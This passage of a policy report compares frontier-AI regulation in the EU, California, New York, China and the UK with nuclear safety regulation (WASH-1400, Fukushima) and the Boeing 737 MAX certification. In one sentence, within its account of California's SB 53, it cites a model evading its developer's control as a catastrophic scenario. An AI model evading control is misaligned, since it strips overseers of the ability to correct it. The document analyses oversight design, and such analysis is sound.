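The October report interprets these provisions, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a checklist. The division closely resembles the one Campos and colleagues proposed, and it also lets the company decide whether to release.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have used over 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the European threshold. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and follow it.

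The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also come about in one of a few ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. This definition provides a partial list of scenarios and a severity threshold. The law does not set a maximum probability or require developers to calculate one.

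California's SB 53 requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessment, its results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risk from models they use internally. The law doesn't require an independent audit or state approval. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, far less than the largest European fines.

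California requires less analysis than the EU's Code but more public disclosure. The Code's signatories must give officials their risk estimates and the evidence behind them, most of which outsiders will never see. A developer in California can publish a fairly thin assessment, but journalists, researchers and competitors can read it, and the company breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

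As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. Illinois has also taken up frontier AI in SB 315.

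### China and the United Kingdom

In China, the government checks certain generative AI services before the public can use them, which neither the EU's rules for advanced models nor American state laws provide for. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. A national standard sets out how to assess a service, largely by asking it banks of test questions and checking that enough of the answers are acceptable.

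This resembles deterministic analysis, since the service passes or fails fixed tests. The tests mostly cover political content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters. They show that a regulator can control entry to a large AI market, but they provide little information about the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack.

The United Kingdom has no comparable duty. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models by agreement with the developers. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety chapter cite the institute as a good example of how to recruit technical staff, but note that it has no regulation to enforce. The EU has the legal power but is short of experts.

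### Where each regime fits

| Regime | Must the developer estimate risk? | Who sets the limit? | Who decides on release? | Closest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, advanced models | Yes, both probability and severity under the Code | Developer | Developer, though the Commission can intervene | Developer's safety case, without prior approval |
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Yes | Provider, within legal requirements | Provider, or a notified body for some products | Self-assessment required by law, with licensed verifiers for some products |
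| California and New York | Yes, but with no set method | Developer | Developer | Self-assessment, made compulsory and partly public |
| China, public generative AI services | No, mainly fixed tests | Government | Government, through registration | State approval based on tests, without a risk model |
| United Kingdom | No | Developer | Developer | Voluntary self-assessment, with government testing by agreement |

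The EU already has much of the design that Touzet and colleagues describe. The law requires an assessment, the Code provides guidelines of a sort, and developers build the models. The missing parts are a risk limit set by someone other than the developer and a decision by the regulator before release.

The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model makes up for some of this. If it found a company's acceptance criteria too weak, it could demand changes, and a few such cases might set a limit in practice. But it would usually be acting after people had started using the model. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but if it has let people download the model, as Meta and several Chinese developers have, a recall cannot remove their copies, so a check after release may be too late.

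## Did making nuclear operators model their own accidents work?

Making nuclear operators in the United States model their own accidents worked well for finding weaknesses, but much less well for measuring how safe a plant is. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked every company that ran a reactor to examine it for severe accidents, so nuclear power offers one of the longest trials of the arrangement that Touzet and colleagues sketch for AI. The companies found hundreds of things to improve. But the NRC does not base a decision on a risk estimate alone, and before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the plant's operator had an alarming estimate that nobody made it act on.

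### The government's model came first

In the 1950s and 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, could estimate how bad a reactor accident might be but not how likely it was. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the NRC, describes a 1965 attempt to estimate the likelihood, in which a contractor put the chance of a catastrophe at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. The commission recognised that these figures were too optimistic and too widely spread to be useful, and it never published the study they were meant for. When a senator asked to see that study in 1970, the commission refused and promised a new one.

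The new study was the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led more than 50 people who spent three years modelling two reactors. The NRC had taken over regulation by the time the final report appeared in October 1975. It promoted the results in a press release, where it put a nearby resident's chance of a fatal injury in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year.

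After complaints from Congress that the summary was misleading, the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that it understated its uncertainty. The data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the analysts could not properly quantify failures with a common cause. The calculations were also so hard to follow that outsiders had struggled to check them. The group nevertheless judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than operating experience had already shown.

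The NRC accepted the criticism. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the study's overall risk estimate as reliable.

This history weakens the case for having regulators do the modelling, because the Atomic Energy Commission had its own reasons to want a reassuring answer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversold the result.

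Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators misled by their instruments shut down pumps that the reactor needed. The Reactor Safety Study had modelled a different design and had not listed that exact sequence. But it had found that small leaks and human error mattered more than most engineers thought, and that the huge pipe breaks regulators focused on mattered less. Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the NRC's research and rules barely reflected this. The study's ranking of dangers was therefore useful despite its poor estimate of total risk, but the NRC had been slow to use it.

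### How a reactor model produces a number

In a reactor model, fault trees give the probability that each safeguard fails, and an event tree combines those probabilities into the frequency of an accident.

Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. It has two diesel generators, either of which can run the cooling pumps, and each has a 5% chance of failing when needed. If both fail, there is a 10% chance that the crew will not restore power before the fuel overheats. (All these figures are invented.)

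If the generators fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. But one botched maintenance procedure could disable both at once. Giving that a probability of 0.002 raises the total to about 0.0045. Multiplying along the branch of the event tree gives

0.05 × 0.0045 × 0.1 = 2.25 × 10⁻⁵ per year,

or about once in 44,000 years. Adding up all such sequences gives the plant's *core damage frequency*, the usual headline result. Almost half of the figure here comes from the common cause, which is the input with the least data behind it.

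Suppose a flood cuts the grid connection and disables both generators once in 500 years. That sequence has a frequency of 0.002 × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, almost nine times that of the first sequence. A model limited to failures inside the plant would leave out nine tenths of the risk even if every number in it were right.

### The request of 1988

After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry ran its own research programme on severe accidents. By 1984 it had concluded that they were extremely unlikely and less harmful than earlier studies had suggested. Bartel describes this as part of an effort to prevent new rules. The NRC largely agreed with the industry, deciding in 1985 that existing plants posed no undue risk. But models of individual plants continued to reveal weaknesses that were cheap to fix.

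The NRC's *Individual Plant Examination for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (Generic Letter 88-20, 1988) therefore asked every operator to search its own plant for such weaknesses and report the results. Operators could make a probabilistic model, use a method from the industry's programme with some improvements, or propose another systematic method. The NRC asked them to use their own engineers as far as possible, so that what they learned would go into procedures and training. This is a better argument for having operators do the modelling than the usual one about who has the information, because a regulator's model might be just as accurate, but the people running the plant would learn less from it.

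The letter gave operators considerable freedom. They could do the required independent review in-house. They also decided which improvements were worth making, and the NRC would insist on changes regardless of cost only if a plant broke existing rules. The letter deferred fires, earthquakes and external floods, which the NRC did not ask about until 1991.

### What the examinations found and changed

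The first round produced 75 submissions covering 108 reactors, according to the NRC's *Individual plant examination program*. The NRC had never defined "vulnerability", so each operator used its own definition. *Perspectives on plant vulnerabilities & other plant and containment improvements* (1996), a review by Sandia National Laboratories, found that operators reported vulnerabilities at only 20% of plants. Most operators nevertheless identified improvements, but did not describe them as fixes for vulnerabilities.

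The second round, on fires and external hazards, went much the same way. The NRC's *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program*, published in 2002, covers all 70 submissions.

| Hazard | Vulnerabilities that operators reported | Improvements made, planned or considered |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | Almost none | At 70% of plants |
| Fires | Two operators, covering three reactors | About 240, from over 60% of operators |
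| High winds, floods and other outside events | None | 64, in 34 submissions |

Many of these changes were simple, such as bolting down equipment, restraining gas cylinders or rewriting a procedure. In the earthquake studies, engineers often found the problems by walking through the plant. The operator of the Quad Cities plant in Illinois first reported serious fire vulnerabilities, then concluded from a more detailed analysis that they did not exist. It made improvements anyway, and included some of them in the new analysis.

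The fire results also show how much risk the first round had left out. In about a quarter of submissions, the estimated frequency of core damage from fire was higher than the frequency from all the internal failures the operator had modelled in the first round, so the second study more than doubled the estimated risk at those plants.

The numbers deserve less trust than the repairs. NRC reviewers checked whether each operator's approach looked reasonable but did not verify its results, and they investigated only four plants in depth. About 80% of the studies of winds and floods contained no probability, because operators could rule out a hazard by showing that the plant met the 1975 design criteria and inspecting it on foot. Methods varied so much that the reviewers warned against comparing plants. Congress's audit office, the GAO (1983), had made the same complaint about the model of the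 Indian Point plants near New York, which many analysts considered the best of its day. A regulator that wants to hold several AI developers to one limit would first need to make their results comparable.

It is hard to say whether all this prevented an accident. American reactors have run for roughly 3,800 reactor-years since the 1988 letter without damage to a core. If the true frequency of core damage were one in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none over that period would be about 68%. At one in 100,000, it would be about 96%. The record is reassuring, but it is only weak evidence that the true frequency is the lower of the two.

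### How an estimate becomes a decision

In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC committed to using probabilistic analysis in all its regulatory work, as far as the data and methods allowed. The analysis was to complement the existing deterministic rules, and one purpose was to remove unnecessarily strict requirements.

The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, applies that policy when an operator wants to change the terms of its licence. Its two measures are the frequency of core damage and the frequency of a large release of radioactive material early in an accident.

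| Estimated increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Estimated increase in large early releases, per reactor-year | NRC's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Will consider the change, normally without asking for the plant's total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Will consider it only if the plant's total is below 10⁻⁴ for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for releases |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Would not normally consider it |

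Suppose the operator of the invented plant wants to test its generators less often, which would raise each one's chance of failure from 5% to 6%. The chance of losing both rises to 0.0056, and core damage frequency rises from 2.25 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.8 × 10⁻⁵. The increase of 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ falls in the middle band, and the total is well below 10⁻⁴, so the NRC would consider the request. If the model included the flood, the increase would be the same but the total would be about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, and the request would fail. The guide expects operators to account for all hazards, at least qualitatively, because a hazard unrelated to the generators' test schedule can determine whether the request is considered.

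Even a change that stays within a band must comply with existing regulations (unless the operator is asking for an exemption), preserve layered safeguards and safety margins, and come with a plan for monitoring its effects. The NRC calls the boundaries "indicative values only" and examines a request more closely the nearer it comes to one. It chose not to let operators drop safeguards solely on the basis of their models, because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing, even in a mature industry.

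The NRC uses risk estimates much more cautiously than an AI regulator would under the arrangement that Touzet and colleagues describe. The NRC uses them mainly to judge small changes to plants that already meet many deterministic rules. The AI regulator would use them to decide whether a new system may be released at all, with few such rules in place.

### Who checks the models, and who must have one

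An operator that wants a requirement relaxed gains from a low risk estimate, just as an AI developer would. The NRC deals with this mostly by controlling the quality of the model. Its *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (Regulatory Guide 1.200) endorses a standard written by two engineering societies. The current edition, ASME's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), comes from a committee that has to balance the interests of those concerned. The standard sets out what each part of a model must contain, at different levels of detail. Peer reviewers organised by the industry then check the model against it.

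If an operator follows this route, NRC staff concentrate on the main assumptions and whatever the peer reviewers flagged, rather than reviewing the basic model in depth. This saves a lot of work, but the regulator may never look at a weakness that the whole industry shares, because reviewers from other plants are unlikely to object to assumptions they make themselves. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC, argued that plant models ignored damage from ageing, treated reactor vessels as unable to fail, and assumed that workers made far fewer mistakes than experience showed.

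The legal duty to have a model is narrower than this activity suggests. Federal regulations have required one for reactors licensed through a newer route, the combined construction and operating licence. The operator must have the model by the time it first loads fuel and must keep it up to date. Among operating plants, this applies to the two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia. Older plants, which make up nearly all of the American fleet, have no such general duty. Generic Letter 88-20 obliged operators of older plants to respond, but they could use another method instead of a model. In 2002 the NRC said it encouraged them to keep their external-hazard studies current but did not require it. Regulatory guides are not binding either.

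In practice, most operators maintain a model because the NRC expects one to accompany many requests for flexibility. This gives them a strong reason to invest in good models without being required to. The incentive works only because operators want relief from strict rules that already exist. AI developers face few such rules, so a regulator could not count on the same incentive.

### Fukushima: the estimate that nobody acted on

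On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in north-eastern Japan. The emergency generators started as designed. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 to 15 metres high flooded the site, which stood 10 metres above the sea, and knocked out most of the generators and electrical switchgear. The three reactors that had been running melted down.

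The Fukushima Daiichi plant was originally designed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres. Its operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised that to 5.7 metres in 2002, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and later to 6.1 metres. Also in 2002, a government earthquake panel warned that a major tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off that coast. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers tested this by modelling the disastrous tsunami of 1896 as if it had started off Fukushima, and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres.

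TEPCO's managers asked the civil engineers' society to study the question further, and built no new defences in the meantime. The company gave the regulator its estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. An official remembered the meeting as polite and lasting 30 or 40 minutes.

According to Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, the company later called the calculation a voluntary trial that assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models", since no such tsunami was known to have originated off the coast of Fukushima. That argument has some merit, because the 2008 figure came from one assumed scenario and was not given a probability. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to act, but in 2025 a higher court overturned the order, holding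 that they could not have foreseen the tsunami.

But the estimate did not stand alone. Geologists had found traces of a huge tsunami that struck the region in the ninth century, and one of them, Yukinobu Okamura, demanded at a regulatory meeting in 2009 to know why the panel had ignored it. TEPCO also had a probability of sorts. Greenpeace International's *Lessons from Fukushima* cites a company study of 2007 that put the chance of a tsunami of 6 metres or more at 10% over 50 years. (Greenpeace campaigns against nuclear power, but the figure came from TEPCO's own team.)

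A 10% chance over 50 years is about one in 475 a year. Such a wave would not always have caused a meltdown, because the reactors stood well above 6 metres. Still, to keep the risk of a meltdown from this hazard alone below the American benchmark of one in 10,000 a year, the plant would have had to survive at least 95% of the waves above its design height. It is hard to see how anyone could have shown that it would, since its seawater pumps were about 4 metres above the sea and much of its emergency power was in basements.

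Some of the failure was due to the models. Japanese operators carried out probabilistic studies voluntarily, and the studies for Fukushima dealt mainly with equipment failing inside the plant. Their estimates of meltdown risk were low because they left out flooding by a tsunami, just as the estimate for the invented plant was low before anyone added the flood.

TEPCO's failure to act was worse, because by 2008 it had a figure missing from its official studies and did little with it. It could have taken precautions without being sure the figure was right, since watertight doors and a spare generator on higher ground cost far less than a sea wall. Another company had built the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake, nearly 15 metres above the sea with past tsunamis in mind, and the plant's reactors shut down safely.

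### A regulator that did not press

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was poorly placed to force the issue because it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 NAIIC, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen and prevented. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, a case of regulatory capture. Regulators had told operators that they need not plan for a long loss of all power because it was so unlikely, and had then asked the operators to write the justification. The commission also found a "distortion of risk management" at TEPCO, a phrase that the International House of Japan (2026) repeats in a ten-year investigation of the accident and the company's safety culture.

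The commission suspected that the earthquake might have damaged vital equipment before the tsunami arrived, which would have meant a second gap in the safety analysis. That suspicion looks weaker now, because Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, later examined one of the disputed emergency power systems and concluded that the tsunami had disabled it.

In June 2007, four years before the disaster, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent a team to review the old regulator at Japan's invitation. The team praised much of the system, but advised the government to clarify how the regulator's role related to that of a separate Nuclear Safety Commission, and suggested that the law could express the regulator's independence more clearly. Japan was free to ignore this advice, and the regulator remained inside the ministry until after the accident.

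The IAEA's 2015 report on the disaster again found that responsibility was spread over several bodies, and that it was not fully clear which of them could order an operator to deal with a safety problem without delay. It also blamed a widespread assumption in Japan that the plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was unthinkable. The 2007 team had therefore identified a real weakness, but it used mild language and had no power to follow up. It was also reviewing the regulator rather than the hazards at each plant, so it had no particular reason to come across a tsunami estimate.

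Requiring AI developers to send the regulator every estimate that undermines an earlier safety finding would be a fairly easy precaution. The EU's Code already contains a similar provision. In Japan, such a duty could have given officials the 15.7-metre estimate in 2008 instead of 2011, although an agency that had asked operators to explain why it need not worry about blackouts might well have ignored it.

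### The dispute over the new American rules

The United States is now changing its own system. In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Donald Trump accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks with too little regard for the downsides of doing so. The order gave the agency 18 months to rewrite its regulations and set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. It also called for thresholds, based on data where feasible, to keep safety assessments focused on credible and realistic risks.

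Supporters of the order can cite the Reactor Safety Study, which showed that some rules were too strict and others too lax. A regulator that spends less time on very unlikely accidents has more for the likely ones. Critics fear that fixed deadlines and political pressure will push reviewers to accept weak analyses. The word "credible" is also a problem, because if officials discard a hazard as not credible before anybody models it, they cannot learn from the model that they were wrong. TEPCO essentially objected to the 2008 calculation because it did not consider the assumed source of the wave credible.

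Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that Congress called for in 2019 with advanced reactors in mind, relies on risk analysis more than the older rules do. While the NRC was drafting it, industry groups objected that a full probabilistic model was too great a burden for small, simple reactors. Safety campaigners objected to relying on such models for designs with almost no operating history, especially if the results were used to justify weaker containment or smaller emergency zones. The campaigners have the stronger argument where a model replaces a physical safeguard, because Lewis and colleagues held that the numbers could be trusted only if there was adequate data.

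The NRC has not yet settled how to judge these models either. In March 2022, it issued a guide for reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant, for a two-year trial. It issued the revised version, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), in August, again for trial use.

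## How did aircraft certification fail on the Boeing 737 MAX?

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX failed mainly because Boeing's risk analysis relied on a wrong assumption about how pilots would react to a fault, and the regulator left Boeing to check much of that analysis itself. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Civil aviation already had most of the arrangement that Touzet and colleagues sketch for AI, so the case is a hard test of it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set limits on risk in advance, the manufacturer modelled the risks, and no airline could carry passengers in a new design until the FAA had certified it.

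### How severity sets the permitted probability

US regulation 25.1309 governs the safety of aircraft systems. Until 2024, according to the text in LegalFix's *§ 25.1309*, it required any failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" to be "extremely improbable". Failures that would only reduce the aircraft's capability or the crew's ability to cope had to be "improbable". Engineers translate both terms into numerical probabilities.

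| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or a clear loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, perhaps with a few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

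Suppose 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 450 million hours in all. At the highest rates allowed, a given catastrophic failure would probably never happen in that time, while a given hazardous failure would happen about 45 times.

The analysis usually follows ARP4761, a guideline from the engineering society SAE International. The manufacturer's engineers list what each system does, ask how it could go wrong, and put each failure in a class. They then check whether the planned design can meet the target for that class, and later whether the finished design does, using fault trees like those in a reactor model. Failures classed as catastrophic are also subject to a deterministic rule that no single fault may be able to cause them, however unlikely the fault is. This rule was in guidance for a long time before the FAA added it to the regulation with a final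 rule in the Federal Register (2024). The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), still lets manufacturers show compliance in other ways.

### Who approves the analysis

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private parties. A unit of Boeing employees acts for the FAA and approves much of what their colleagues submit. The best account of how this worked on the MAX is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up this review after the second crash, with experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

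Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, and could assign about two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. At the start of the MAX project, the FAA let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans, which set out how the company would prove compliance. The FAA handed over more as the work went on, including safety documents on the software that later caused the crashes.

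According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and US airlines had lost one passenger in more than a decade. This record shows that extensive delegation is compatible with very safe flying, but not how much delegation contributed, since pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control deserve some of the credit. The MAX was far less safe, with two fatal crashes in somewhat over half a million flights.

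### How MCAS passed

The MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than the previous 737's and sat differently on the wing, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to counter this. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air grew too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

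Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. In March 2016, after flight tests showed poor handling near a stall, managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser further. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the limit for each activation rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not redo its safety analysis, because its engineers considered high speed the critical case. The analysis therefore covered the third version of the software's requirements, while the FAA certified the aircraft with the fifth.

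MCAS took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, so one faulty sensor could set it off. This was easy to overlook under the rules for modified aircraft, which focused on what the manufacturer had changed and what those changes affected. The sensor was the same as on the older 737, and MCAS did not affect it, even though MCAS depended on it. Boeing did study sensor failures across the whole aircraft, but only the worst combination, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives false readings. It considered that combination extremely improbable and never examined the simpler, more likely case of one false reading.

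A false activation of MCAS counted as "hazardous" at worst, which meant a limit of 1 in 10 million. To meet it, Boeing multiplied the chance of a system failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in certain conditions at the time:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷.

The system itself could therefore fail as often as once in 10,000 hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this purpose. The figure was also barely relevant to the accidents, because both aircraft were in the first minutes of an ordinary flight.

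The classification depended most on Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, one to notice the problem and three to act. The figure came from FAA instructions to test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The reviewers found no study that supported using it for airline crews, and traced the three seconds to guidance from the 1960s, when pilots watched their autopilots more closely. NASA research had found that airline pilots often took much longer, even when they expected something to go wrong.

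The redesign made this assumption far more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so the movement before the pilots responded would be:

| Pilots respond after | With the original limit of 0.6 degrees | With the new limit of 2.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.1 degrees |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Under the new limit, pilots who reacted slowly faced more than twice as much stabilizer movement as those who reacted quickly, although they had been no worse off under the original limit. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing reasoned that several activations were no worse than one, because the crew would fully undo each before the next.

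Boeing had evidence against the four-second assumption. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result "catastrophic". If Boeing had based the class on that test, the permitted probability would have fallen by a factor of 100, and the company could not have relied on a single sensor. As in the invented hacking example, the outcome depended on one judgement about human behaviour made by the company seeking approval.

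### What the FAA did not know

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found the 10-second result in at least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of it. The committee found no evidence that any of them, or Boeing itself, told the agency. FAA rules did not require Boeing to do so.

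Other warnings stayed inside the company. In 2015, one of these representatives asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in 2016, a representative raised concerns about false readings and repeated activation, but colleagues discounted them. The chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted so slowly.

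Some of the silence was deliberate. In 2013, Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A representative of the FAA in Boeing's unit concurred. The company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX, which could have cost it between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Hours after managers approved the more powerful MCAS in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. (The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.)

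The committee calls this a "culture of concealment", while the Joint Authorities Technical Review puts more weight on scattered paperwork and too few staff. Its members found that parts of the FAA had heard of MCAS, but that Boeing had split the description across several documents and sent them to separate groups of officials. Key safety information also arrived too late to influence the design. The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report without Republican co-authors, but they had an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The international team worked for about five months and focused on the certification process. The two explanations are compatible, because Boeing had a motive to make MCAS look unimportant, and an office with two technical staff per programme was unlikely to piece together the evidence of its importance.

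### An estimate of 15 more crashes

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea. The previous day, a different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely, after a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told them to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. Pilots could stop MCAS, as Boeing had assumed, but Boeing was wrong to treat this as a dependable safeguard.

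The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November that told crews how to handle a runaway stabiliser. The agency had mentioned MCAS in a draft but deleted the reference. In December, its analysts estimated that without a software fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people.

The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and repeatedly said that it lacked the data to justify grounding them. The estimate of 15 crashes may have looked less urgent to officials than it does in hindsight. Over the 450 million flight hours of the invented fleet above, it amounts to one crash every 30 million hours. About 300 MAX aircraft were flying that winter, so at that rate the chance of another crash between late October and early March would have been about 1%. An official who expected new software within months could have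 concluded that it would probably arrive before another crash.

That reasoning has two serious flaws. One crash in 30 million hours is more than 30 times the limit for a catastrophic failure, so the aircraft no longer met the standard that had justified its certificate. The estimate was also uncertain, and a crash after the new design's first 17 months in service was a strong reason to suspect that the true rate was higher. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and all 157 people on board died.

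China, the European Union and Canada, among others, grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. In an interview that December, the FAA's head of aviation safety said he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. Unlike at Fukushima, the regulator had produced the alarming figure itself and had three months to act on it. This suggests that a risk estimate needs a rule, set in advance, for what must happen if the estimated risk is too high.

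### What the United States changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions answer specific failures on the MAX:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA may not delegate approval of critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about human behaviour behind them.
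- The FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it, and can fine company supervisors who interfere with their work.

The last provision addressed a documented problem. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived "undue pressure". In February 2024, an expert panel that the new law created reported that retaliation was still possible in Boeing's reorganised unit, for instance through decisions on pay.

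Congress also relaxed one requirement. The MAX lacks the central alerting system that newer airliners use to help pilots deal with several warnings at once, because the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that installing one was impractical and too expensive. The 2020 law set a two-year deadline, after which the FAA could not certify further models without such a system. When two later versions of the MAX were about to miss the deadline, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

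Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, activate only once per event and leave the pilots enough control to override it. The FAA appointed a panel of safety and flight-test specialists to evaluate the new design independently. Their conclusions appear in the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

### Foreign regulators make their own checks

Before the crashes, foreign regulators largely accepted the FAA's findings under mutual recognition and made limited checks of their own. Those checks had some value. The European regulator, EASA, recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of how failures spread through the whole aircraft, but Boeing kept the analysis as an internal document.

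After the crashes, other regulators no longer relied on the FAA's approval alone. The FAA cleared the redesigned MAX in November 2020, but EASA and Canada carried out their own reviews and test flights before clearing it in January 2021. EASA got Boeing to commit to developing an additional source of angle-of-attack data, and Canada required a procedure for silencing a false stall warning. China approved the changes in December 2021, and its airlines resumed passenger flights only in 2023. EASA also said it would examine later Boeing designs more closely. These separate reviews took longer and duplicated work, but they made an FAA mistake less likely to spread to every country that used the aircraft.

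### How much authority Boeing has regained

The FAA took back only part of the role it had delegated to Boeing. In 2019, it stopped letting Boeing issue the final certificate confirming that each finished MAX matches the approved design and is safe to operate. It did the same for the larger 787 in 2022 because of production faults.

The FAA renewed Boeing's general authority in May 2025 for three years. From 29 September 2025, Boeing could again issue final certificates for some aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La FAA rend à Boeing l'autorité de certifier la navigabilité des 737* (2026). Over eight months, the agency saw comparable production quality in its own weeks and Boeing's, and it returned the task to Boeing in full from 20 July 2026, as FAA (2026) announced. The decision does not let Boeing approve its own new designs, although the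 headlines of Walsh's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (2026) and AP's *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes after years of safety* (2026) could suggest that it does.

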